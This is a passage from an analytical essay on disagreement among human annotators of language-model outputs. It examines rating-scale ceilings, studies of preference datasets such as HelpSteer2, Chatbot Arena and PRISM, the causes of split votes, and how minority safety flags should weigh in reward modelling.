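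An easier option is to estimate an output's quality from one group of annotators and disagreement about it from another. In a pilot study, Götz-Hahn and colleagues collected two separate sets of 50 ratings for each of 600 videos. The average of five votes from one set had a rank correlation of 0.8 with the average of the other set, compared with 0.9 when they used all 50 votes from both. A few votes from other people therefore give a usable ranking, though the ceiling remains a problem.

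Controlling for the average rating in a regression risks removing any real effect of quality on disagreement along with the false one created by the scale's ceiling. Mestdagh and colleagues instead divide the observed standard deviation by the largest one possible at that average. This works best away from the ends of the scale. Five whole-number ratings that average 4.8 can only be four 5s and a 4, so their spread adds no information beyond the average. If all five ratings are 5, the ratio is undefined because both standard deviations are zero.

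A more ambitious approach estimates quality and disagreement together. *A Structural Equation Modeling Approach for Modeling Variability as a Latent Variable* (Feng and Hancock, 2022) describes a model in which each group of scores follows a bell curve with its own mean and variance. The model estimates how the means and the logarithms of the variances move together across groups. If each group is one output's ratings, a negative covariance means more disagreement about worse outputs. The model also accounts for the uncertainty in a variance calculated from a few ratings. Calculating each variance first and then analysing it as if it were exact produces more false positives. *Gaussian distributional SEM* (2024) describes related models in which the variance of measurement errors depends directly on an unobserved quantity, which could be quality.

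Feng and Hancock's basic model uses a bell curve, however, which has no ends, so fitting it to ratings from 1 to 5 would make the effect of the ceiling look like real agreement. Mestdagh and colleagues discuss one solution, which is to assume that opinions lie on an unlimited hidden scale and that the ends of the rating scale cut them off. Another is the distribution that Nawała and colleagues use for such ratings, which has one parameter for the centre and one for the spread. Either way, the result depends partly on assumptions about unobserved opinions. For example, stretching the top of the hidden scale would make opinions about good outputs look more varied.

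Paired comparisons have no ceiling, because an annotator can still prefer one of two excellent outputs. Erosheva and colleagues suggest using them to separate the strongest grant proposals. To test whether annotators disagree more about bad outputs, a researcher needs bad pairs and good pairs with the same quality gap. The researcher can't infer that gap from the votes being tested, because the Bradley-Terry model treats any divided pair as a close one. The researcher could instead plant the same factual error in one output of each pair, although one more error may matter less in an answer already full of them.

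### What a sound test would look like

A sound test would use outputs from the whole scale, with about as many near 2 as near 4, and would keep the ones that annotators reject or argue over. A fairly large group of annotators would rate the outputs for quality. With a small group, more outputs would score 2 partly by chance when their true quality is closer to the middle, where we expect more disagreement anyway. A second group would rate every output, so that researchers could subtract each person's overall severity before measuring disagreement.

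The simplest check is to compare outputs that the first group placed at 2 with those it placed at 4. Both are one point from an end of the scale, and with a = 0.2 the expected variance is 0.6 for each. If annotators use the two ends of the scale in the same way, a clearly higher variance at 2 would be hard to explain by the ceiling. With five ratings per output, the variance for a single output is uncertain by about 70%, assuming opinions are roughly normally distributed. Averaging over 200 outputs at each level reduces that to about 5%, which is usually enough to detect a difference of 20%.

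The same annotators would also vote on pairs of bad outputs and pairs of good outputs, with an outside measure used to match the quality gap across the two kinds of pairs. These votes matter more for reward models than the ratings do, since reward models usually learn from comparisons. If ratings of bad outputs vary more but votes on bad pairs split no more often, there is little reason for a reward model to treat those pairs differently.

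## Do votes on language-model outputs split most over the worst ones?

The available data don't show that votes split most over the worst outputs. Votes split most when two outputs are close in quality, and most of the agreement figures below reflect the difference in quality between outputs rather than how good they are. Only one of the studies reports agreement at each level of quality. Its annotators agreed most about the worst answers, although the method used to calculate agreement could have produced that result.

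### Early evidence from summaries

The best-known figures come from an early RLHF project at OpenAI. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models of up to 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using people's choices between pairs of summaries. The models were far weaker than today's, but the paper is still useful because it reports agreement for several types of pair:

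| Comparison | Who voted | Agreement | Score gap that would produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two summaries from one policy trained on human feedback | Researchers | about 65% | 1.2 |
| Two summaries from the supervised baseline | Researchers | 73% | 1.7 |
| A baseline summary and a human-written one | Researchers | about 80% | 2.1 |
| All training comparisons | Hired annotators | 72% | 1.6 |

The supervised baseline is a model trained only to imitate human-written summaries. The last column applies the Bradley-Terry model and assumes that all pairs of one type have the same score gap. If each person independently prefers the better summary with probability p, two people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)².

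The researchers agreed least when comparing two summaries from the same trained policy, which are likely to be similar in quality. They agreed most when one summary was a fairly random sample from the baseline and the other was written by a person. A score gap of 2.1 instead of 1.2 would explain the whole difference in agreement, even if people judge good and bad summaries equally consistently. These two results therefore show an effect of the quality gap, but they are little evidence of whether agreement depends on how good the summaries are.

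If anything, the table is evidence against the idea that bad outputs split votes. The trained policies generally wrote better summaries than the baselines. Annotators gave a perfect 7 out of 7 to 45% of the summaries from the largest trained policy and 20% of those from the baseline of the same size. Yet the researchers agreed less when comparing two summaries from a trained policy than when comparing two from the baseline. This is weak evidence, since the 73% has a margin of four points either way. Training against a reward model may also make a policy's outputs more alike, which would narrow the quality gap between them.

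Gooding and Mansoor (2023) reanalyzed the same votes in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and argued that the quality gap between two summaries strongly influences agreement. In one of their examples, the votes split 11 to 11 between summaries that both asked, in slightly different words, whether to revisit childhood places on a road trip across the US. In another, all 22 votes went to a summary that clearly described a post about dating a married man, over one that included the baffling sentence "This is not what friends see when they look at me."

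In these examples, people agreed about the pair with a bad summary and split over two decent ones. But Gooding and Mansoor chose them as illustrations, and a bad summary differs widely in quality from a good one. They noted that there was little research on how agreement depends on the gap in quality between outputs. Two equally garbled summaries might have split the vote as evenly as the two about the road trip.

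### Do people agree less as models improve?

Some researchers claim nearly the opposite, that agreement falls as models improve because the remaining differences are subtle. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories by frontier models that reason before answering with stories by closely matched models that don't. Seven annotators voted on each pair. Their average Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, was 0.070, and two annotators chose the same story barely more than half the time.

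The paper attributes this partly to the small differences in quality between the stories. The same annotators voted 7–0 on three pairs where the difference was clear. Three pairs are weak evidence, and chance could easily account for one of them, since seven coin tosses all come out the same once in 64 tries and the pair numbers run to at least 58. Still, the unanimous votes suggest that people can agree about strong models' outputs if one is clearly better.

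*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found a similar pattern in long answers to research questions. Agreement was fairly low across six systems, several of them similar in quality, but rose substantially when the comparison included only a strong, a middling and a weak system. Adding or removing similar systems can therefore greatly change an agreement figure, even if the annotators' consistency stays the same. This is range restriction again, and it makes agreement figures from different studies hard to compare.

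Neither study separates the effect of the quality gap between outputs from the effect of their overall quality. The story comparison avoids the ceiling of a rating scale because annotators chose between stories instead of rating them, but it has no matching set of stories by weak models. The study of research answers includes a weak system, but only alongside better ones.

The share of close contests also varies by task. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* counted comparisons in which the winner took no more than 60% of the decisive votes. These made up 14.2% of comparisons in a dataset of generated images and 41% in one of generated code. Again, the figures describe how often the competitors were nearly level, which can happen with two excellent image generators or two terrible ones.

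### "Both are bad" votes

We can learn more about absolute quality from Chatbot Arena's "both are bad" button. Chen and colleagues divided pairs of unchanged models into thirds by average strength. Voters rejected both answers 20.4% of the time for the weakest third, 16.3% for the middle third and 14.5% for the strongest. Weaker models produced more unacceptable pairs, as expected, but the difference was only about six percentage points.

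These percentages don't measure disagreement, because normally only one person votes on each pair of answers. A rejection rate of 20% could mean that everyone would reject the same fifth of the pairs, or that one voter in five would reject any given pair. People agree completely in the first case and often disagree in the second, but the Arena totals would be the same. The figures also depend on which models the site chose to compare. According to *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the site collected more votes on models of similar strength because those are the hardest to rank.

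Ties are hard to interpret for a related reason. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found that they are most common between models with nearly equal win rates. But *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that the difficulty and subjectivity of the user's query predicted draws better than the closeness of the models' ratings. Across three datasets, rating systems that ignored draws predicted results 1% to 3% better in relative terms.

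Ties on hard queries might be a sign that quality level matters, since both models are more likely to fail on them. But the voter may also be unable to tell a correct proof from a wrong one, and so may declare a tie even between a good answer and a bad one.

The trend in "both are bad" votes allows an indirect check. Over the first seven and a half months of 2024, the share of these votes rose by about 14 percentage points for the same pairs of models, and the share of decisive votes fell by almost as much. Voters began to reject both outputs in many comparisons where they would previously have picked a winner. If those earlier choices had been close to random, removing them should have made the remaining votes more consistent, and the stronger model should have won a larger share of them.

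The stronger model won about 66.5% of decisive votes, with no trend. If the lost votes had been random, its share should have risen by about 4 points, by a rough calculation. Chen and colleagues' 95% interval for the actual change is −1.9 to +1.9 points. So voters seem to have favoured the stronger model about as often as usual when choosing between answers they would later have rejected.

This is limited evidence against the idea that people choose erratically between poor answers. The votes that changed probably involved borderline acceptable answers rather than the very worst ones, which voters were already rejecting in 2023. The figures also describe models rather than individual answers. The weaker model sometimes gives the better answer, so a vote for it doesn't necessarily mean that people would disagree about that pair. Other changes in how people voted could also have hidden a rise.

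### Agreement at each level of quality

Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, come closest to testing the claim directly. They wrote 90 prompts about Korean culture and society and collected answers from 31 models, ranging from 1.3 billion to over 100 billion parameters. Two annotators from a group of fifteen rated each answer from 1 to 5, using a rubric and a reference answer that would deserve a 5. The two annotators gave the same score 52.2% of the time, differed by one point 30.7% of the time, and differed by more 17.1% of the time.

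Agreement was highest for answers with a score of 1 and fell steadily towards 5. Son and colleagues conclude that annotators usually agree about poor responses but often differ over which ones are very good. The uses task in the children's creativity study showed the opposite pattern. Son and colleagues' result makes sense if the worst answers failed in obvious ways. For example, some of the models' Korean answers were full of stray English words, and others broke off partway through.

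Annotators rated answers one at a time, so the gap between two answers couldn't have caused this pattern. The ends of the scale probably don't explain it on their own either, since they should increase agreement at 5 as well as at 1, but agreement was lowest at 5.

A more serious problem is how Son and colleagues measured agreement. They took the answers to which one annotator had given a particular score and calculated how often the other annotator gave the same score. As with the conference committees' rejections, agreement calculated this way looks higher for more common scores. Low scores may well have been common in this study, as some of the models had little training in Korean.

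Calculating a separate kappa for each score would correct for this, but the same rating would still decide both which level an answer belongs to and whether the annotators agree about it. A third annotator's rating would be a better guide to the answer's quality.

Evidence from translation is similar but weaker. In *Generating bilingual example sentences with large language models as lexicography assistants* (2024), annotators judged dictionary examples that language models had written in French, Indonesian and Tetun, a language of Timor-Leste. They agreed more about the Tetun examples, and the paper suggests this was because the mistakes were more pronounced.

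However, the French examples were almost too good for a useful comparison, since annotators said yes to each quality criterion for over 95% of them. When nearly every answer is yes, chance-corrected agreement can be very low even if annotators almost always give the same answer. For example, if two annotators each say yes 95% of the time and agree on 92% of examples, their kappa is only 0.16. The Tetun examples probably varied more in quality, which would raise chance-corrected agreement even if annotators were no more consistent about the bad ones.

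Overall, these studies are weak evidence that people agree more about very bad outputs. People may still disagree more about outputs that are poor but not hopeless, such as an otherwise helpful explanation with a serious error. None of the studies compares votes on bad pairs with votes on good pairs that have the same quality gap, so the claim about low-consensus comparisons remains untested.

### A test with existing data

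HelpSteer2 is the most suitable existing dataset for this question. It contains about 12,000 pairs of outputs, and three to five annotators rated both outputs in each pair from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues released the individual ratings, including those for pairs that the standard version leaves out because of high disagreement. Annotators had clearly diverging preferences on 24% of the pairs. On 15% of all pairs, at least one annotator rated the first output two or more points higher while another did the same for the second.

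A researcher should use this fuller release. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that the dataset's creators removed ratings from annotators who often disagreed with others. This and other quality checks raised the weighted kappa for helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.706, and a further stage raised it to 0.791. If annotators disagree more about bad outputs, this filtering could have removed much of the evidence.

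The analysis could start with the pairs that five people rated. Two annotators' ratings would be used to estimate roughly how good the outputs in each pair are and how far apart they are in quality. The other three annotators would each count as a vote for the output they scored higher. We could then compare how often those votes split when both outputs are near 2 with how often they split when both are near 4 and the gap is the same. Repeating this with every possible choice of two annotators would make better use of the data.

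Converting ratings into votes also removes most of the effect of how harshly each annotator rates. That harshness would be difficult to estimate in HelpSteer2 because about 1,000 people annotated it and few of them rated the same outputs.

Two ratings are still a noisy guide to both quality and the gap. One way to deal with this is to simulate annotators whose opinions vary equally at every level of quality, round their opinions to whole numbers between 1 and 5, and repeat the same analysis. Only a difference clearly larger than the simulated one would count as evidence that quality level affects disagreement.

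The number of bad pairs may be the main limitation. If votes split on about half the pairs in each group, the difference between two groups of 1,000 pairs has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, which is just small enough to detect a difference of 5 points. With only 200 pairs in each group, the standard error is 5 points, and even a fairly large effect could go unnoticed.

The researcher should also check how similar the outputs in each pair are. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reports that votes between closely related models on Chatbot Arena were more one-sided than the models' scores predicted. For instance, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while the two models' results against other models implied it would win 60.3%. This is probably because near-copies differ in only a few details, so people compare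 them on those details and mostly agree about which version is better.

In more recent Arena data, votes were also more decisive between models with more similar wording. An increase of one standard deviation in similarity had the same effect as widening the score gap by 12%. Bakshi and colleagues studied whole models, so the same may not hold for individual answers. If it does, votes could split more on pairs of bad answers than on pairs of good ones with the same quality gap, because bad answers may be less alike. Two correct answers to a factual question often look similar, but one bad answer might be a needless refusal and the other a confident invention, so annotators would have to weigh different kinds of fault against each other.

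The summarisation data could provide a second test. Stiennon and colleagues released over 64,000 comparisons, including thousands between two summaries from their earliest and smallest baseline. A researcher could compare annotator agreement on these pairs with agreement on pairs from later, better models. Most comparisons have only one vote, but each annotator also answered some questions from a shared pool, and a few pairs have more than 20 votes.

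A study of human-made paintings has nearly the right design. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, selected 150 Chinese paintings from good, medium and poor groups. Five experts in each of three styles rated the paintings and, after a two-day break, compared them in pairs. All five experts made the same choice in 42.4% of comparisons. Zhao and colleagues plan to release the raw votes, which would let anyone check whether experts split more over two poor paintings than over two good ones. If the three groups are equal in size, there should be about 200 pairs of poor paintings, enough to detect only a large difference. The same design with a few thousand language-model outputs, including many bad ones, would give a much clearer answer.

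## Does a split vote mean error, an unclear task or different tastes?

A split vote can reflect error, an unclear task or different tastes, and the votes alone don't show which. Researchers who read samples of disputed pairs attributed more of the disagreement to taste than to errors, and the most common disagreement was over how long an answer should be. But people change their minds when they judge the same outputs again, so some apparent differences in taste may be unstable judgments.

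### What divided annotators in two datasets

Zhang and colleagues studied pairs with what they call diverging preferences. In MultiPref, a pair qualified if annotators disagreed about which output was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. HelpSteer2's annotators had rated each output separately, so the researchers inferred each person's preference from the difference between their two ratings, counting one point as slight and anything larger as significant. By this definition, preferences diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

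The method may explain part of that difference, because rating outputs separately misses some preferences. Wang and colleagues found that in 45.5% of HelpSteer2 pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators consistently preferred one output when they compared the two directly.

Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories:

| Type | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
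|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One output complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both outputs refuse | 20% | 0% |
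| Errors | Mistakes, invented facts or broken output | 14% | 24% |

The percentages add up to about 160% for each dataset because one pair can have several causes.

In one of the pairs that split over length, a user asked "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" One answer went through the factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depended on the person. In a pair with an unclear prompt, a user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One output introduced itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other displayed a database prompt and asked what to do next, and both are reasonable readings of the request.

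The errors category includes a question about how to find a generator of a mathematical group, an element from which all the others can be produced. One answer recommended the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. An annotator who knew number theory would probably reject that answer, but it might look authoritative to someone else.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences. They say that factors such as length, technical level and unclear prompts influence more than 75% of them. Errors play a part in a minority of cases, though still in nearly a quarter of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

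The mix of causes also depends on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from a dataset designed to test whether models give harmful answers, so it isn't surprising that its annotators disagreed over refusals more often. A dataset of medical or coding prompts would presumably have a different mix.

Agreement varies by topic in a way that fits the idea that taste causes some split votes. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts voted on each of 5,651 pairs of research reports and were unanimous on 57.8%. Kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.476 for science and technology, but 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. Experts can check more of the claims in a legal report, which leaves less room for taste. However, the legal reports in each pair may also have differed more in quality, which would also raise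 kappa.

### How far to trust these labels

The frequencies come from small samples. Zhang and colleagues developed their categories on 100 diverging pairs from each dataset, and three of them then coded another 50 from each. A figure of 24% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points with 100 pairs and about 12 with 50. The ranking of length above errors is fairly reliable in MultiPref but less so in HelpSteer2, where the figures are 44% for length and 24% for errors.

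The coders agreed moderately well. Kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as agreement. A measure that gives partial credit for overlapping sets was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2.

Even if the coders had agreed perfectly, they could have been wrong about why annotators voted as they did. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) suggests that this risk is real, though it covers a different task, natural language inference, in which annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another. It compared the reasons linguists had assigned to disagreements with reasons based on annotators' own explanations, and agreement was only 0.30 on the same partial-credit measure. In about 13% of the data, annotators gave the same label but had understood the text differently, so annotators can disagree even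 when their vote is unanimous.

Another problem is that the coders looked only at diverging pairs. Suppose the two answers also differ noticeably in length in 40% of unanimous pairs. Then a difference in length wouldn't predict disagreement, even though a coder could point to it in 40% of diverging pairs. To show that length divides people, we would need the same labels for a sample of unanimous pairs, ideally from coders who don't know how anyone voted.

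Annotators' voting histories could provide another check. MultiPref's 189 annotators each judged about 225 pairs. If some regularly chose the shorter answer and others the longer one, that would be good evidence of different tastes. If nobody leaned consistently either way, people probably notice length on one pair and ignore it on the next. HelpSteer2's annotators averaged only about 75 pairs each, so their individual tastes would be harder to estimate.

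Developers often discard disputed pairs without finding out why they are disputed. Wang and colleagues' filters for HelpSteer2-Preference, for example, removed roughly 30% of its pairs. When building HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues suggested that annotators might disagree widely because the task was too subjective or because they had missed something important. Subjectivity would justify keeping both opinions, while an oversight would justify correcting one of them.

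### Asking the same person twice

Suppose 100 annotators vote on a pair and split 50–50. They may all have chosen at random, or half may firmly prefer A and the other half B. If they vote again a month later, the total will be about 50–50 in both cases, but only about half will repeat their earlier vote if they chose at random, while all will if they have firm preferences. Repeating the vote can therefore help show whether a split comes from individuals being inconsistent or from differences between people.

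With ratings, we can estimate how much disagreement comes from stable differences between people and how much from people changing their own answers. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) reports a correlation of 0.673 between different annotators' judgments of the same images. When people judged images again after five months, their new answers correlated at 0.788 with their old ones. Roughly, then, 67% of the variation is shared by everyone, another 12% is stable differences between people (0.788 − 0.673), and the remaining 21% is people changing their own answers. So nearly two thirds of the apparent disagreement between people (21 of the 33 points) would have occurred even if one person had done all the judging.

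Annotators can also disagree with one another more than with themselves. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of pairs of model outputs on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again with the order reversed, every new rating was within one point of the old one. But agreement between annotators, where 1 is perfect, was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for similarity of form. Being within one point is a lenient test on a five-point scale, but these annotators still seem to have had fairly stable views that differed from one another's.

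The most direct evidence for preferences between chatbot answers is the small repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. People chose the same side again 68% of the time overall, 59% of the time when their first preference was slight, and 73.9% of the time (34 of 46) when they had first called one answer much better. The difference between slight and strong preferences is plausible, but with so few comparisons it could be due to chance.

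These people were judging answers to their own questions, and one answer in each pair drew on their personal history. The researchers had also chosen pairs that differed substantially. Nearly a third of the choices still changed, even though people in that position should have as firm a basis for a preference as anyone.

That doesn't mean a third of the votes were mistakes, because we would expect the same overall result if people had real but fairly weak preferences. Someone who picks A 80% of the time will give the same answer twice in 68% of cases (0.8² + 0.2²). The study also let people answer "about the same" and counted a move from "slightly better" to a tie as a change, so outright reversals were probably less common than the figures suggest.

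### Answers without an opinion

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many annotations don't express a preference. They divide responses into four types. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to give one, a problem familiar from opinion polls. A constructed preference is formed on the spot from whatever the person happens to notice. A measurement artifact comes from a failure in the process, such as misreading the output or the scale. A genuine preference may be firm or still forming.

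They looked for these types in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers from 1 to 100. Among 683 pairs of closely matched items scored by the same person, 136, or 19.9%, had scores at least 15 points apart. This figure is hard to interpret as a measure of instability, because the prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 pairs but the answers were also identical in only 65. In the rest, people may have given different scores because the answers were different. An appendix gives a rate of 54.9% for a much wider pool of 43,933 pairs, which probably has the same problem.

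A stricter selection left 44 cases in which the same person had scored the same answer from the same model twice. The researchers classified 25 of these (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, four (9%) as measurement artifacts and one (2%) as a genuine preference that was still forming.

In the clearest example of a non-attitude, a person said "Hello" to a model, got a friendly offer of help, and scored that same reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The paper's example of a constructed preference is a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which one person scored 87 and then 54. The answer could look balanced or evasive, depending on what the reader has in mind.

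Ghafouri and colleagues chose the 44 cases because they had gaps of at least 15 points, so the 57% is a share of conflicting scores and doesn't measure how often annotators in general have no opinion. The researchers also had to judge whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about each exchange. They classed all 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, which follows almost automatically from the view that nobody has real preferences about greetings.

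I would also hesitate to treat an unstable score as an unstable preference.

Someone might think the friendly greeting is fine every time but have no fixed idea of what number "fine" deserves. In a direct comparison, the same person would presumably always choose it over a rude reply.

People's broader views about chatbots may be steadier than the scores they give. For *PRISM-X* (2026), 530 PRISM participants returned after about 22 months and read their own earlier descriptions of how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that the description still represented their preferences. This probably overstates stability, because it is easy to agree with something you once wrote. But it suggests that some annotators have lasting preferences and apply them unevenly to particular answers.

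### What repeat tests miss

A repeat test can't detect annotators who consistently apply different standards. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, one person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and a third may want steps to follow. Each could vote the same way every time, so their disagreement would look like a difference in taste, even though it might disappear if the instructions specified which kind of help mattered. To find out, a researcher would have to ask annotators how they understood the criteria, or give some of them a more precise definition and see whether the votes change.

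Asking the same annotator again also won't reveal consistent mistakes. Someone who doesn't know what the Sieve of Eratosthenes does will probably make the same choice next week. If the second vote comes too soon, annotators may repeat their first answer from memory.

Waiting longer to repeat a question creates a different problem, because people may have good reasons to change their minds. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people over three to five sessions which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. On average, people changed their answers to repeated questions 6% to 20% of the time. Some participants' choices seemed to depend on fewer factors as the sessions went on, while others' varied without a clear pattern. We can't tell from the votes whether a simpler rule reflects more careful thought or just fatigue.

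### When both outputs are bad

None of these studies separates pairs of bad outputs from other pairs, so we can only make an informed guess about why people split over the bad pairs. At least three reasons are plausible: annotators may have no basis for choosing, they may weigh the faults differently, or some may miss a fault that others see.

Annotators seem most likely to have no basis for choosing when both outputs are hopeless, such as two strings of gibberish. Repeated votes would then be close to chance, and a tie or "neither is valid" option would let annotators report the problem.

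People can have preferences even between two answers that don't do what the user asked. In 20% of the diverging MultiPref pairs, both outputs were refusals, yet at least one annotator had a significant preference. For example, when a user asked why Latinos are privileged, one output said that everyone is capable of both privilege and oppression, while the other apologised and corrected the assumption. These pairs are evidence that annotators don't always choose at random when neither output is helpful, although refusing isn't always a bad response.

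Conflicting faults could matter more when both outputs are poor but usable. One answer might be complete but contain a false claim, while the other is accurate but cut off halfway. The closest evidence comes from the kidney study, in which Keswani and colleagues found that people were most consistent when seven of a patient's eight features favoured one side. They were less consistent when the features were evenly balanced, with two or four on each side.

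However, evenly balanced patients are also closer overall, so this may be the familiar effect of a small quality gap. A better test would compare two pairs with equally small gaps, one with similar faults and the other with very different ones. The finding may also not carry over from choosing between patients to choosing between chatbot answers.

There is a little direct evidence that annotators miss faults. Two of the four measurement artifacts in PRISM involved a model that repeated the user's message. One person scored such a reply 47 one time and 1 another, and a different such reply received 91 and 50. The score of 1 suggests that the annotator could recognise the failure but overlooked it the other time. Two cases can't show how common this is, but they do show that scores for even an obvious failure can vary without any difference in taste.

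*AIR* (2025) offers an indirect hint that votes on bad pairs are noisier. The researchers trained language models on pairs with similar score gaps but different quality levels. Models did 9.35 points better across benchmarks when the better output in each pair had scored at least 8 than when it had scored 6 or less. The paper suggests that poor outputs add noise, but the models trained on higher-scoring pairs also learned from better examples, which could explain the improvement even if every judgment of the bad pairs was consistent.

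My best guess from all this is that random choice dominates among hopeless outputs, while missed errors and conflicting faults dominate among mediocre ones.

That is conjecture, but a study could test it. The same annotators would judge pairs of good outputs and pairs of bad outputs twice, with ties allowed, and give a short reason for each vote. Some of them would then see a list of the errors in each output before voting a third time. If the split disappears in that group, the likely cause was a missed error.

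### Telling the causes apart

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They also say that judging an individual's consistency takes at least 15 to 20 repeats. At the recommended rates, HelpSteer2's annotators would have had only about four to six repeats each, so a project like that could estimate the group's overall consistency but not each person's.

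Repeats work best alongside written reasons and the option to reject both outputs. The responses in this table follow from the likely causes, but most of them still need testing:

| Likely cause | Signs | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal outputs | Many ties and slight preferences; votes change on a repeat | Record a near-tie |
| No opinion | Votes change on a repeat; reasons are missing or trivial | Allow "no preference" and give these votes little weight |
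| Missed error | The split disappears when annotators see the error | Check the facts and correct the votes |
| Unclear prompt | Reasons show different readings of the request | Clarify the prompt, or keep both readings |
| Unclear criteria | Votes are stable, but people define "helpful" differently | Define the criteria and collect new votes |
| Different tastes | Votes are stable, and each person favours the same style across many pairs | Keep a record of both preferences |
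| Conflicting faults | Reasons name different faults in each output | Ask about each fault separately |
| Two unacceptable outputs | Annotators choose "neither is valid" | Record that both failed, without naming a winner |

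## Are low-consensus comparisons the ones that matter most for safety?

Some low-consensus comparisons are among the most important for safety, but a split vote is a poor guide to how much harm an output could do. People disagree about many borderline requests where little is at stake, and they sometimes agree that an answer is safe because nobody noticed what was wrong with it. A minority's objection can still matter even if the majority is probably right, because letting a harmful answer through is usually much worse than refusing a harmless request.

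### When two votes should beat three

The argument for treating split comparisons as safety-critical is that harmful outputs are among the worst a language model can produce, and people differ in what they consider harmful and in which harms they notice. If a developer records only which output won the vote (the majority label), the reward model learns nothing about a minority who saw a problem.

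Suppose two of five annotators flag a chatbot's answer as harmful, so the majority label is "safe". Suppose also that releasing a harmful answer counts as a loss of 10 and needlessly refusing a harmless request counts as a loss of 1. If two flags out of five mean a 40% chance of harm, the expected loss is 4 (0.4 × 10) for releasing the answer and 0.6 (0.6 × 1) for refusing. Refusing is therefore the better choice, even though most annotators saw nothing wrong. With these losses, refusing is better whenever the chance of harm is above 1 in 11, or about 9%.

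The same problem arises when annotators prefer the answer to a refusal by three votes to two. A majority label records only that the answer won. A soft label records that 60% preferred it, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to that label still scores the answer about 0.4 higher than the refusal. For the refusal to score higher, the developer has to account for the harm each choice could do, for example by scoring each output on its harsher judgments instead of its average one.

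The weak step in this example is treating 40% of the votes as a 40% chance of harm. Suppose each annotator independently flags 60% of the harmful outputs they see and 10% of the harmless ones. The chance that a flagged output is really harmful then depends on how common harmful outputs are:

| Flags out of five | Chance of harm if 2% of outputs are harmful | Chance of harm if 10% are harmful |
|---|---|---|
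| 1 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 6% | 26% |
| 3 | 47% | 83% |

Two flags justify a refusal in the second case but not in the first. A single flag doesn't justify a refusal in either case, because the other four people who looked at the output saw nothing wrong with it.

However, this calculation assumes that all annotators are equally likely to notice the harm. If it is visible mainly to people with a particular background or training, one flag from such a person could outweigh the absence of flags from four others.

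### Who notices the harm?

There is some evidence that majorities miss unsafe replies. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In one part of the dataset, trust and safety experts and a crowd of 104 Americans from a range of backgrounds judged the last reply in each of 350 conversations. The experts called the reply unsafe and the crowd's majority called it safe in 30% of conversations. The reverse happened in 4%.

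A majority vote on a small panel can easily hide a minority's concern. If 30% of people would call a reply unsafe, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five randomly chosen annotators will flag it, but only a 16% chance that three or more will.

The experts' labels aren't a perfect standard, though. The experts were staff who write the safety guidelines, and the crowd may have known less about what those guidelines prohibit. "Unsafe" also covered political opinions and endorsements of brands and celebrities, so some replies the crowd passed may have broken a rule without being likely to hurt anyone.

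Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, give an example from the same data of how a verdict can depend on who votes. A user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully answered that it would be there when they returned. Of the 104 annotators, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among Black annotators, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White annotators. By my calculation, a panel of five people like these Black annotators would have an 84% chance of a majority for "unsafe", compared with 25% for five people like the White annotators.

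That case is unusually stark. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (*Whose View of Safety?*, 2025) ran a larger study with 1,000 generated images and 637 annotators, recruited in roughly equal numbers from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. They found real but modest differences between groups. The probability that a Black annotator would rate an image as more harmful than a White annotator would was 0.57, where 0.5 means no difference.

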